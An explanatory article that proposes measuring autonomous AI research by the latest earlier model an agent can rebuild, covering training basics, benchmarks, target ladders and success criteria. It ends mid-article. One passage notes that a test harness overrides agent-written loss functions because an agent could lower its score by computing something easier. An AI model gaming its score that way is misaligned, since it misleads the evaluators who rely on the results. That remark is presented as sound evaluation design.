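# Measuring autonomous AI research by the latest earlier model an agent can reproduce

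## What the measure is and why it was proposed

In autonomous AI research, an AI system designs, trains and tests AI systems without a person steering it. One way to measure progress is to find the latest human-built model that an AI agent can rebuild on its own with a given compute budget. An agent that could rebuild GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but not GPT-3, from 2020, would fall between those two on the scale.

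As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet had an agent try to reproduce a full series of earlier models, such as GPT-1 through GPT-4. There are only a few proposals and some experiments that each cover part of such a series.

### How people build a language model

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. To build a model, developers first gather a very large body of text, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and junk, and set aside a small share for testing. Then they choose an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns the tokens so far into a prediction of the next one. Almost every current model uses some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in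 the architecture. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters.

Pre-training starts with random parameters. The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the real tokens more probable. It does this over and over, for thousands of steps in a small run and far more in a large one. The number to watch is the loss, the average of the model's errors over N tokens:

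L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so builders also compute the validation loss, which is the loss on the text they kept aside. Lower is better. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Since e to the power 3.28 is about 27, a model with that loss is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

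Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into something people can use. Builders train it further on examples of good answers, and then on its own answers, rewarding those that people prefer or that an automatic checker finds correct. Throughout both stages, they test the model on exam questions, programming problems and whatever else they care about, and use the results to change the data or the settings.

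Both stages matter when judging whether one model matches another. When OpenAI published the pre-training losses of its own models, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close, although the models are almost three years apart. It attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The comparison may be misleading, because OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on and the models do not all use the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. But if the explanation is even roughly right, an agent that trained a model to match GPT-4's pre-training loss would nearly have matched GPT-5.2's too, while still being far from having built GPT-5.2.

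An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It writes code, launches an experiment, reads the output and decides what to try next, without a person intervening. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions. For example, the company Prime Intellect has run agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each agent receives a working training script with baseline settings and tries to reach the target loss in fewer steps. The company lists the harness used with each model: GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Kimi K2.7 in kimi-code, and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a better harness could raise it without any change to the model.

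### The definition

The measure uses a series of target models M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ, called the ladder, with release dates t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. Each target comes with a success criterion (how good the new model has to be, and on which test), a budget (how much compute and time the agent may use) and rules on information (what it may read, copy or download). Reproduction means training a new model that meets the criterion, so downloading GPT-2's published weights would not count as reproducing GPT-2, even though they would pass any performance test.

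Let pᵢ be the probability that a single run of the agent meets the criterion for Mᵢ, within the budget and under the rules. The evaluator fixes a threshold q in advance, for instance 50%. Then

score = the largest i for which pᵢ ≥ q

and, if the model driving the agent came out on date T,

lag = T − t(score).

If no target reaches the threshold, the agent has no score on that ladder and its lag has no value.

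An example with two fictional agents and four fictional targets shows how the numbers work. Each agent makes ten runs at each target.

| Invented target | Release | Agent A (model released July 2026) | Agent B (model released January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | March 2020 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Birch | June 2021 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cedar | September 2022 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Dogwood | January 2024 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

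With a threshold of 50%, agent A's score is Cedar and its lag is 46 months. Agent B's score is Dogwood and its lag is 36 months. The agents are six months apart, but the latest models they can reproduce are sixteen months apart, so the lag is shrinking. If the lag were constant, the latest reproducible model would advance by one year every year.

The example also shows that the lag depends heavily on the success threshold. At a threshold of 80%, agent A's latest reproduced model would be Birch and its lag would rise to 61 months, with the same results. Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% (the 95% interval), so the evidence that agent A meets the threshold for Cedar is weak, and stronger evidence would require paying for more training runs. The lag also moves in jumps, because targets come out at irregular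 intervals. If agent B had managed only Cedar, its lag would have been 52 months, longer than its predecessor's, even with a higher success rate.

The formula takes the latest target that clears the threshold, even if the agent fails at an earlier one. This can happen because a later model is sometimes easier to build, for example when it has better public code or a better-documented recipe. A stricter evaluator could require the agent to clear the threshold on every earlier target as well. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The release date of the agent's model is therefore often later than the date its developer could first have used it. The same is true of the targets, so the two delays at least partly cancel, though not fully if they have changed over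 the years.

### Where the idea comes from

It is unclear who first proposed measuring agents by the latest model generation they can rebuild. Versions of the idea appear in several places, and most began with something smaller than a whole model. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asks agents to reproduce the human improvements behind successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun. The paper presents this as an evaluation of model autonomy, on the grounds that automated science depends on agents that can reproduce results. The tasks already form a sequence of steps, but the steps are successive training recipes for one small model rather than successive model generations.

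In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explained when public records of this sort make good evidence. The task should resemble real AI research and development (R&D), as training a language model does. Many people should have worked on it, so that its history shows roughly how much human effort the progress took. Agents should also be able to compete under comparable conditions. Also that month, Sherwood and co-authors argued for testing agents on past AI breakthroughs.

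A past breakthrough is attractive as a test because somebody has already achieved it. The evaluator knows that a solution exists, has some idea of the compute and people it took, and can compare the agent's result with the original. An open research problem offers none of this, and if an agent fails at one, nobody can tell whether the agent was poor or the problem had no solution. The drawback of using a past breakthrough is that the agent's model may have been trained on descriptions of it.

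In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoided that drawback in a different way. Their evaluation uses a technique so recent that the agents' models had never seen it. The agents have to discover their own way to improve a model as much as the technique does, which is harder than reproduction. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

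### Two neighbouring measures

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It summarizes results on many tasks, mostly in software, as a number of hours, whereas the ladder uses a single kind of task and its result is a past model. Measuring the time horizon also requires tasks hard enough for the newest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR staff warned the measurement was extremely noisy.

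*RE-Bench* is closer to the ladder in subject. Wijk, Lin and colleagues built seven small research problems at METR and gave them to human experts and agents under the same conditions. Each problem comes with a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips) and a way to check the score during the attempt. One task is to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on the chip. Others are to repair a model's damaged embedding, to predict the best settings for a large run from small ones, and to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the benchmark's strong reference solution.

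The experts did better relative to the agents when more time was allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the top agent. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people did, and occasionally one was excellent. On one problem, both models tested, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote kernels that ran faster than those of all nine experts who tried it.

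Those models are long out of date, but the pattern has persisted. In a July note, METR (2026) still described agents as ahead of people at low budgets and behind them at high ones, and cited RE-Bench and PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, as examples. METR calls the budget at which the two are level the expenditure horizon.

RE-Bench compares an agent with an expert over a working day on one clearly defined piece of research engineering. Wijk and colleagues warn that their problems are smaller and clearer than the real work and give quicker feedback. The ladder instead compares an agent with the finished product of a whole team, and the agent has to do all the pieces and make them fit together.

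### Reasons for wanting it

Most people who follow AI have some sense of what GPT-2 could do and how GPT-4 differed from it, so "the agent can rebuild GPT-2 but not GPT-4" means something to them that a normalised benchmark score doesn't. This is useful when the audience includes legislators, but the statement may sound more precise than it is, because the result depends on what the evaluator accepted as GPT-2.

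The ladder also gains a new target with every model release, whereas someone has to write harder tasks once agents solve all of those in a fixed set. The expenditure horizon has an end point too. METR expects that at some stage extra money spent on agents will no longer run into diminishing returns faster than money spent on people, and after that there may be no budget at which the two give equal results. The ladder still has a ceiling at any given moment, because nobody can reproduce a model that does not exist yet. An agent able to rebuild the model that drives it would have a lag of zero, and its successors would then have the next release as a target. The drawback is that the newest targets are also the most expensive to train and the least documented.

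The most important reason for the measure is early warning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It adds that AI has not reached this point and may never do so. In *Automating AI Research*, however, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he called reluctant. If he is even roughly right, governments and AI companies would want advance warning.

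Companies have already written rules that depend on some measure of this kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) collects them. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model whose effect equals giving every one of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind also has a category for machine-learning R&D. Anthropic's threshold is the closest to measuring agents against a series of earlier models, because its unit is past progress. But it concerns the speed of progress, which can't be inferred just from how far the latest model an agent can reproduce lags behind the newest one, because agents could rebuild last year's model and still add little to next year's.

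So long as the lag is large, full automation of AI research is probably some way off. Building a successor takes everything that building an old model takes, plus new ideas, so an agent that cannot train a three-year-old model, even with public methods and enough compute, is unlikely to be able to train the next one. Wijk and colleagues reason similarly about their own benchmark, arguing that if agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, they probably cannot automate the experts' work. A lag that shrinks from one agent to the next is a reason to investigate further, but a small lag is much weaker evidence that full automation is close. The measure also covers only full automation, and agents that fail at every target could still speed up a laboratory's work a great deal.

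OpenAI's figures suggest why agents that do well on individual tasks might still find it hard to reproduce a whole model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. An agent that had to do one task of each kind, with no retries and independent failures, would complete both about 28% of the time. Real agents can retry, so the true figure for a reproduction could be well above that, but a reproduction also has many more than two steps.

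OpenAI argues that the law should require laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but its own numbers come from internal work that outsiders cannot repeat. Anyone with enough chips could repeat a measurement based on reproducing published models, at least for the earlier ones, which makes it a useful check on what companies report about themselves. CSET also considers better indicators valuable and existing benchmarks insufficient, but it doubts that new data would settle the argument about where AI research is heading. Experts who expect an acceleration and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works, so both could see the same shrinking lag between agents and the models they can reproduce and keep their opinions.

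## Which earlier models to use as targets

OpenAI's series from GPT-1 to GPT-4 is the obvious set of targets. Researchers know these models well, and each could clearly do things the previous one couldn't, but OpenAI disclosed less and less as the series went on.

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on BooksCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 unpublished books that its compilers no longer distribute. It trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI kept that collection private, though outsiders have since built an open imitation. The GPT-3 paper gives the model's size, its main settings and the share of each text source, but names two of those sources only as Books1 and Books2. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights and withdrew the original model from its paid service in January 2024, so an evaluator can't run it on a new test and has to rely on the scores in the paper. The GPT-4 report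 omits the model's size, architecture, data and compute.

### Other possible ladders

Some developers publish nearly everything about their models. Pythia, which the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, is a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, and anyone can download the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of each model saved during training). *OLMo* (2024) observes that most earlier releases had included only weights and the code to run them. The OLMo project added the training data and the code for training and testing. In *Open Language Model*, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) reports that it trained four variants of about 7 billion parameters on at least 2 trillion tokens each and released the training logs. An evaluator can use logs like these to compare an agent's run with the original at every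 stage and see where the agent's run went wrong.

Each Pythia model is 1.4 to 2.6 times the size of the next smaller one, but they all share a release date, so they cannot by themselves show a change in the lag. The OLMo models have different release dates, with OLMo 2 coming out nine months after the first. Open families go back only to 2023, and none of their models was the best in the world when it was released.

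The targets could be famous systems from several fields, in line with the proposal by Sherwood and co-authors to test agents on past breakthroughs. They might be AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012; AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself; and GPT-2, the 2019 language model. An agent that reproduced all three would have shown more breadth than one that had only trained language models. But the targets are unevenly spaced, with gaps of five years and then a little over one, and they have no score in common. Later targets also don't always need more compute. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips just to generate AlphaZero's games, and outside estimates put its training compute well above GPT-2's. An agent with a modest compute budget could therefore reproduce GPT-2 but not the earlier AlphaZero.

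The targets can also be successive ways of training one fixed model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Each record took about 4% off the previous one on average, a far smaller step than a model generation, although one brought a speedup of 30%. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* has 19 tasks of this kind, and in each one the agent starts from the previous record's script. Prime Intellect instead reports the share of the gap to the human record that an agent closes, so its score doesn't depend on how people happened to divide their progress into records. All the scripts are public. However, an agent can reproduce these records without collecting a dataset, training a large model or doing any post-training.

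The figures below come from the developers' papers and release pages, except those marked as estimates. The GPT-4 estimates are based on an unconfirmed 2023 report by the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

| Target | Release | Parameters | Training data | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million labelled images | Paper, code; the dataset was already public |
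| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Not stated | 44 million self-play games (chess) | Paper, later pseudocode; no weights |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 books, read 100 times; no token count | Paper, weights, some code |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web text; no token count | Paper, weights (in stages); no data |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | Detailed paper; no weights or data |
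| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not disclosed (estimate: 1.8 trillion) | Not disclosed (estimate: 13 trillion tokens) | Test results only |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | About 300 billion tokens each | Weights, data, code, checkpoints |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | Detailed paper, weights; no data |
| OLMo | February 2024 | 7 billion | At least 2 trillion tokens | Weights, data, code, logs |
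| OLMo 2 | November 2024 to March 2025 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 to 6 trillion tokens | Weights, data, code, logs, checkpoints |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on any one token | 14.8 trillion tokens for its base model | Paper, weights; no data |
| Delphi, largest model | 2026 | 25 billion | 600 billion tokens | Weights, data pipeline, code, checkpoints |

### How much a generation is worth

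The releases of GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are 8, 15 and 34 months apart. If an agent's model came out in September 2026 and the latest target it can reproduce is GPT-3, its lag is 76 months. A small improvement that let it reproduce GPT-4 would cut the lag to 42 months.

It is hard to say what an agent has shown by reproducing the next GPT model in the series, because model size, training compute and team size all grew at once. GPT-2 had 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1, and GPT-3 had more than 110 times as many as GPT-2. Outside estimates put the growth in training compute at very roughly a hundredfold per generation. The GPT-1 paper had four authors, the GPT-2 paper six and the GPT-3 paper 31. OpenAI credited well over two hundred people for GPT-4, including those who worked on its safety and release.

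The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 may mainly reflect spending on more chips. OpenAI made everything bigger but kept the architecture almost unchanged, apart from a pattern of attention (the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones) that needed less compute. More recent work suggests that such a step can require little insight. In 2026 Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, released a suite called Delphi, inspired by Pythia. Its models use between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP, and a single recipe sets the size and training settings for each budget. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* recounts that the team fitted a curve to its smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest one in advance. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss, using 300 times less compute than the large run. An agent that had this recipe and could train the small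 models would need few new ideas to train the large one.

Reproducing GPT-3 would still take a good deal of engineering. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 350 GB, more than four H100s can hold, so an agent would have to split the model across many chips and keep them working together. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) warns that problems inevitably come up the first time a team trains at a larger scale. The Marin team dealt with them by monitoring its run closely and changing the recipe along the way. An agent that can only carry out a plan fixed in advance might therefore do well on small targets and fail on a large one, even with unlimited money.

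The same run shows why the original team's size can be a poor measure of difficulty. When it began in June 2025, the team was down to one full-time research engineer, with a few PhD students giving advice when their dissertations allowed. Google, whose chips the team used, says the resulting model was the best open-source base model at its release. The Marin engineer could look up things that a much larger group had to work out in 2020.

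An evaluator can partly separate scale from ideas by choosing smaller steps between targets. The GPT-3 paper reports scores for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. An agent that reproduces these models in order of size with one recipe mostly shows that it can handle scale. An agent that matches successive speedrun records, all on the same eight chips, shows that it can improve a recipe. Combining the two into one score makes the result easier to announce but less informative.

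### When the orders disagree

The measure's definition sorts targets by release date and so assumes, often wrongly, that later models are better and harder to build. Among GPT-3 (2020), the first OLMo (2024) and Marin's Delphi model with 6.7 billion parameters (2026), each later model is smaller and used less training compute. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 8 × 10²² or a little more for OLMo. Marin lists 3 × 10²⁰ for the Delphi model. If these three were the targets, an agent with only enough compute for the Delphi model could reproduce the latest one and have a lag of months, even though, according to Marin, models of that scale stay near chance on tests such as multiple-choice exams.

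Size is no better as a guide to performance. On one 2026 comparison, a model with 275 million parameters outscores one with 3.4 billion. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 helps to explain how this can happen. It predicts the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more data. Marin's model is large for its compute budget, with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens. The same compute could train a model with 275 million parameters on about 170 billion tokens. With DeepMind's constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the predicted loss is 2.60 for the large model and 2.53 for the small one. A later refit by researchers at Epoch AI gives 2.52 and 2.54, so it is safer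 to call this a tie, even though the large model is 24 times the size of the small one. The formula assumes that both train on text of the same quality, so the small model would have the lower loss if its data were better.

"The latest model reproduced" therefore has no clear meaning until the evaluator says what earns a model its place on the ladder. One reasonable rule is to admit a model only if, on a score chosen beforehand, it beat every model released before it:

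keep Mᵢ only if sᵢ > max(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where sᵢ is the score of Mᵢ. The order by date and the order by score then agree by construction. A small research model from 2026 drops out, so nobody can get a short lag by rebuilding it. An agent can still pass a later target and fail an earlier one, but it will at least have built a better model.

The rule excludes nearly all the open model families, because they trailed the best closed models when they came out. An evaluator can still use them by dating each model to the day when any model first reached the same score. Even a well-known target like Llama 2 needs this adjustment. It came out four months after GPT-4 and was clearly weaker, so an agent that matches it has reached an older level of performance than Llama 2's release date suggests.

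The measured lag also depends on which score the rule uses. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), a report in the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes a code model from the start-up Mirendil. The company says one researcher and a group of agents pre-trained the model from an empty repository. It also says the model predicts code in seven outside repositories better than the base models of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, both from 2026, and worse only than Kimi K3. The lag would be close to zero on a ladder that used this score, but the same model might only match a much older one on general knowledge or ordinary prose. The company has published nothing that would show whether it does. The model would not count as an agent's result in any case, because a person set the direction and stepped in at key points.

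A single score for the whole GPT series is hard to find. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for tracking pre-training loss, points out that running GPT-2 or GPT-3 on most modern tests makes little sense, and that GPT-4 scored near the maximum on most tests from their time. OpenAI's own series of losses starts with GPT-3.5 because the company measures loss on its internal code, and earlier models had seen too little code for a fair comparison. Pachocki suggests that loss on general text could still cover both old and new models, which makes it the best candidate for ranking a long series of targets. Even on this scale, though, a later model may not rank above an earlier one. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is about level with the much later GPT-5.5.

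### Models with secret recipes

An agent can match the results of GPT-4 and most of the leading models since, but nobody outside the company that built the model can check whether the agent used the same method. The same problem has already come up with human developers. According to thezvi, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's private test text and reported a loss of 0.819, which it described as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is unusually clean because the two companies used the same text and the same tokenizer. It shows that Microsoft had caught up on this measure, but not how much of the recipe Microsoft had worked out, replaced with something else, or learned through its long partnership with OpenAI.

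Even when the recipe is public, developers rarely follow it. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B, a model trained by a scattered group of people who coordinated through a blockchain. It matches Llama 2, but its builders used a Llama 3-style architecture and about 1.1 trillion tokens, a little over half of what Llama 2's largest version was trained on. They reached a 2023 result partly by using what the field had learned since. Most agents would do the same unless the rules forbade it, so a three-year lag does not show that an agent does research as people did three years ago.

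Open targets such as OLMo are better than secret ones such as GPT-4 for finding out what an agent can't do, because a failure to match a secret target is hard to interpret. The original developer may have had private text that no amount of skill could replace. An evaluator also can't give the agent the same compute as the original team, or half of it, when nobody outside knows how much that was. And there are no logs to show whether the agent fell behind in the data, the architecture or the training itself. Secret targets are worth adding once the agent can rebuild the open ones. Matching GPT-4 is closer to research, because the agent has to find its own method, whereas it can rebuild OLMo by following the published code line by line.

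### After reasoning models

Up to GPT-4, OpenAI's successive base models were a fair record of its progress. Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. From then until late 2025, the gains came mostly from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI acknowledges that working through a problem step by step improves a model's answers without lowering its measured loss.

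DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented early example. DeepSeek trained it from a finished base model by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of the answers as the main reward. In the version trained without worked examples, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. An agent that reproduced only the base model would have done the more expensive part of the work, but not the reinforcement learning that made R1 famous.

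Base models are improving again, however. thezvi sees a huge improvement in pre-training from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, beginning with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI says its current losses are below 0.8. Dropping pre-training targets would therefore be a mistake.

Product names are a poor guide to which base models exist. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tried to identify them from outside by giving each model multiple-choice questions about dated events and finding the date after which it began to guess. From the results, the author suspects that every Claude Opus model from 4.7 onwards comes from one pre-training run, with data up to late December 2025, and that GPT-5.6 has a different base model from GPT-5.5. The author stresses that this is speculation, and the quiz could not distinguish two separate runs on text collected up to the same month. If the suspicion about Opus is right, a ladder that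 listed every Claude release would count one base model several times.

It therefore makes sense to keep two ladders. The first would have base models as targets and loss on general text as the score. On the second, the agent would receive a base model and have to match the model its developer trained from it. *PostTrainBench* already works much like the second ladder. It gives an agent a small base model, such as Qwen3-4B, and one H100 for ten hours, and the agent tries to raise the model's score on a particular test. The best agent averaged 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-following versions. The targets are not ordered by date, but an evaluator could order them by choosing base models from successive years.

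An agent might then be four years behind in pre-training and one year behind in post-training, and an average of the two would describe neither. An evaluator who insists on a single number would have to ask the agent to reproduce complete reasoning models, starting from random weights. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the data and code for every stage, so it is one of the few such targets for which an evaluator could trace a failed attempt to its cause.

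## What counts as having reproduced a model

Two public projects time how quickly people can train "GPT-2", but they use different versions of the model as the standard. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the target is a loss of 3.28, which represents the smallest GPT-2. In Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a new model has to beat the largest GPT-2 on a suite of tests. Someone could claim that an agent had reproduced GPT-2 after it met either target, but an agent that meets the speedrun's target could still be far from meeting nanochat's.

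An evaluator can require the new model to match the target's loss on a chosen text, its average score on a set of benchmarks, or its score on each benchmark, or can require that the new model be built with the method the target's developers used. These criteria run roughly from weak to strong. A model that matches every benchmark score also matches the average, but otherwise meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting another.

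### The same validation loss

The speedrun measures loss on FineWeb, an open collection of web text. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the target loss of 3.28 comes from Karpathy's replication of GPT-2 in a program called llm.c, so it is strictly the loss of a copy. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes that replication, which used 10 billion tokens of FineWeb and eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk on Prime Intellect's experiments, gives the usual interpretation that a model with the same loss as GPT-2 performs about equally well.

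Loss is cheap to measure and responds to small improvements. But a loss per token only allows a fair comparison when both models cut the text into the same tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, and there are fewer of them. Bits per byte (BPB) corrects for this:

BPB = L / (b · ln 2)

L is the loss per token, b is the average number of bytes per token on the test text, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts the loss to bits. If a token averages 4.5 bytes, a loss of 3.28 is 3.28 / (4.5 × 0.693), or about 1.05 BPB. A model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss of 2.92 with tokens averaging 4 bytes, or 3.64 with tokens averaging 5 bytes. An agent could therefore get below 3.28 just by switching to shorter tokens, while an equally good model with longer tokens would fail.

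BPB still depends on the text it is measured on. When nanochat changed its dataset in March 2026, its validation BPB fell from about 0.746 to 0.719, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* warns that the new figure is not comparable with earlier ones. The speedrun avoids both problems because its rules, listed in *modded nanogpt*, forbid changing the training or validation token streams.

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) built a test environment on the speedrun that fixes the loss function as well as the data. It overrides any loss function the agent writes, because a program could otherwise lower its score by calculating something easier. They accept that this also rules out real improvements to the loss function.

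Even an honestly measured loss can be misleading. A model trained on FineWeb has been trained on the same kind of text as the test, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a different selection of web pages. The new model might therefore match GPT-2's loss on FineWeb but be worse at other things. An evaluator relying on this loss would also wrongly reject a capable model that was trained mostly on books and so predicts web text less well. Post-training can raise a model's loss on web text while making the model more useful.

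### The same average on a set of benchmarks

The nanochat target is a score above 0.256525 on CORE, a measure from the 2024 paper on DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing training datasets. CORE combines 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. To average tests with different numbers of answer options, it rescales each accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

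A model that gets 40% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would give 25%, scores 0.20. On this scale, GPT-2's average is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* presents its leaderboard as modelled on the speedrun, with the CORE score in place of validation loss. There are several other differences.

| | NanoGPT speedrun | nanochat |
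|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 model | Smallest, 124 million parameters | Largest, about 1.5 billion parameters |
| Criterion | Loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb | CORE score above 0.256525 |
| Source of the target | Karpathy's replication | OpenAI's own model |
| Training data | Fixed | Free to change |
| Training time on eight H100s, March 2026 | Under 1.5 minutes | 1.80 hours |

The nanochat target takes more than 70 times as long to reach as the speedrun target on the same hardware, yet a ladder would list both as GPT-2, with the same release date and so the same lag. Nanochat also allows changes to the data. One nanochat record cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours by switching to a dataset from Nvidia, which the speedrun's rules would forbid. An agent that is good at choosing data could therefore do much better in nanochat than in the speedrun.

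An average can hide large differences. A model that was 0.10 better than GPT-2 on half the tests and 0.10 worse on the other half would have the same average score. An agent can also raise the average by choosing training text that resembles the tests. An evaluator could also wrongly reject a good model, because CORE doesn't test the long, coherent writing that made GPT-2 famous. A model that wrote equally well but knew fewer facts would fail.

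### Why loss and benchmarks can disagree

The loss is an average over every token, including punctuation, stock phrases and people's names. A multiple-choice score depends only on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, and further training swaps the two probabilities. The loss on the right answer falls by only 0.03, but the model now gets the question right. Another model could lower its loss much further by predicting punctuation better, without changing any of its answers.

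The nanochat records contain a small reversal of this kind. The record of 2 February 2026 had a BPB of 0.7450 and a CORE score of 0.2578. The next record, three days later, had a slightly worse BPB (0.7465) but a better CORE score (0.2602). These were single runs, and the difference in CORE is small enough to be chance. The two March records are better evidence because nanochat averaged CORE over several runs for each. Average CORE rose from 0.2571 to 0.2690 while BPB barely changed, from 0.71854 to 0.71808, so an evaluator looking only at loss would have judged the two recipes equal.

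Neither score necessarily predicts how a model will respond to further training. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) fine-tuned several home-trained models and OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 on the same set of instructions, then had a language model compare their answers. OpenAI's weights consistently won. Before a follow-up experiment with longer training, Thomas gave a 90% chance that the new models would have a lower test loss than the earlier ones, and a 90% chance that they would still follow instructions worse than GPT-2. These forecasts show that a builder can expect a model's loss to improve without expecting it to follow instructions as well as the original.

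### The same abilities, task by task

An evaluator can avoid the problem with averages by requiring a match on every test, which is a stricter standard. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (suzyahyah, 2025) describes a replication trained on the open imitation of GPT-2's dataset. It matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, but not on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, or on the perplexity (e to the power of the loss) of Wikipedia text. It would have counted as a successful reproduction if HellaSwag had been the only test.

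The match should usually be one-sided, so that the new model can be better than the target but not worse. Otherwise an agent would fail for building a model that was better than GPT-2 at arithmetic. Even a one-sided match will reject some models that are better overall, because newer recipes and datasets strengthen different abilities.

Requiring a model to match on many tests also produces failures by chance. Suppose that a new model is exactly as good as GPT-2 on all 22 CORE tests, but has a 5% chance of falling below the permitted limit on each one. If the tests are independent, it has a 32% chance (0.95²²) of passing all of them. To reduce the overall chance of a false rejection to 5%, the evaluator would have to reduce the chance per test to 0.23% by widening the permitted shortfall on each test by about 70%. A model might then pass despite a very weak result on one task.

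### The same method, implemented again

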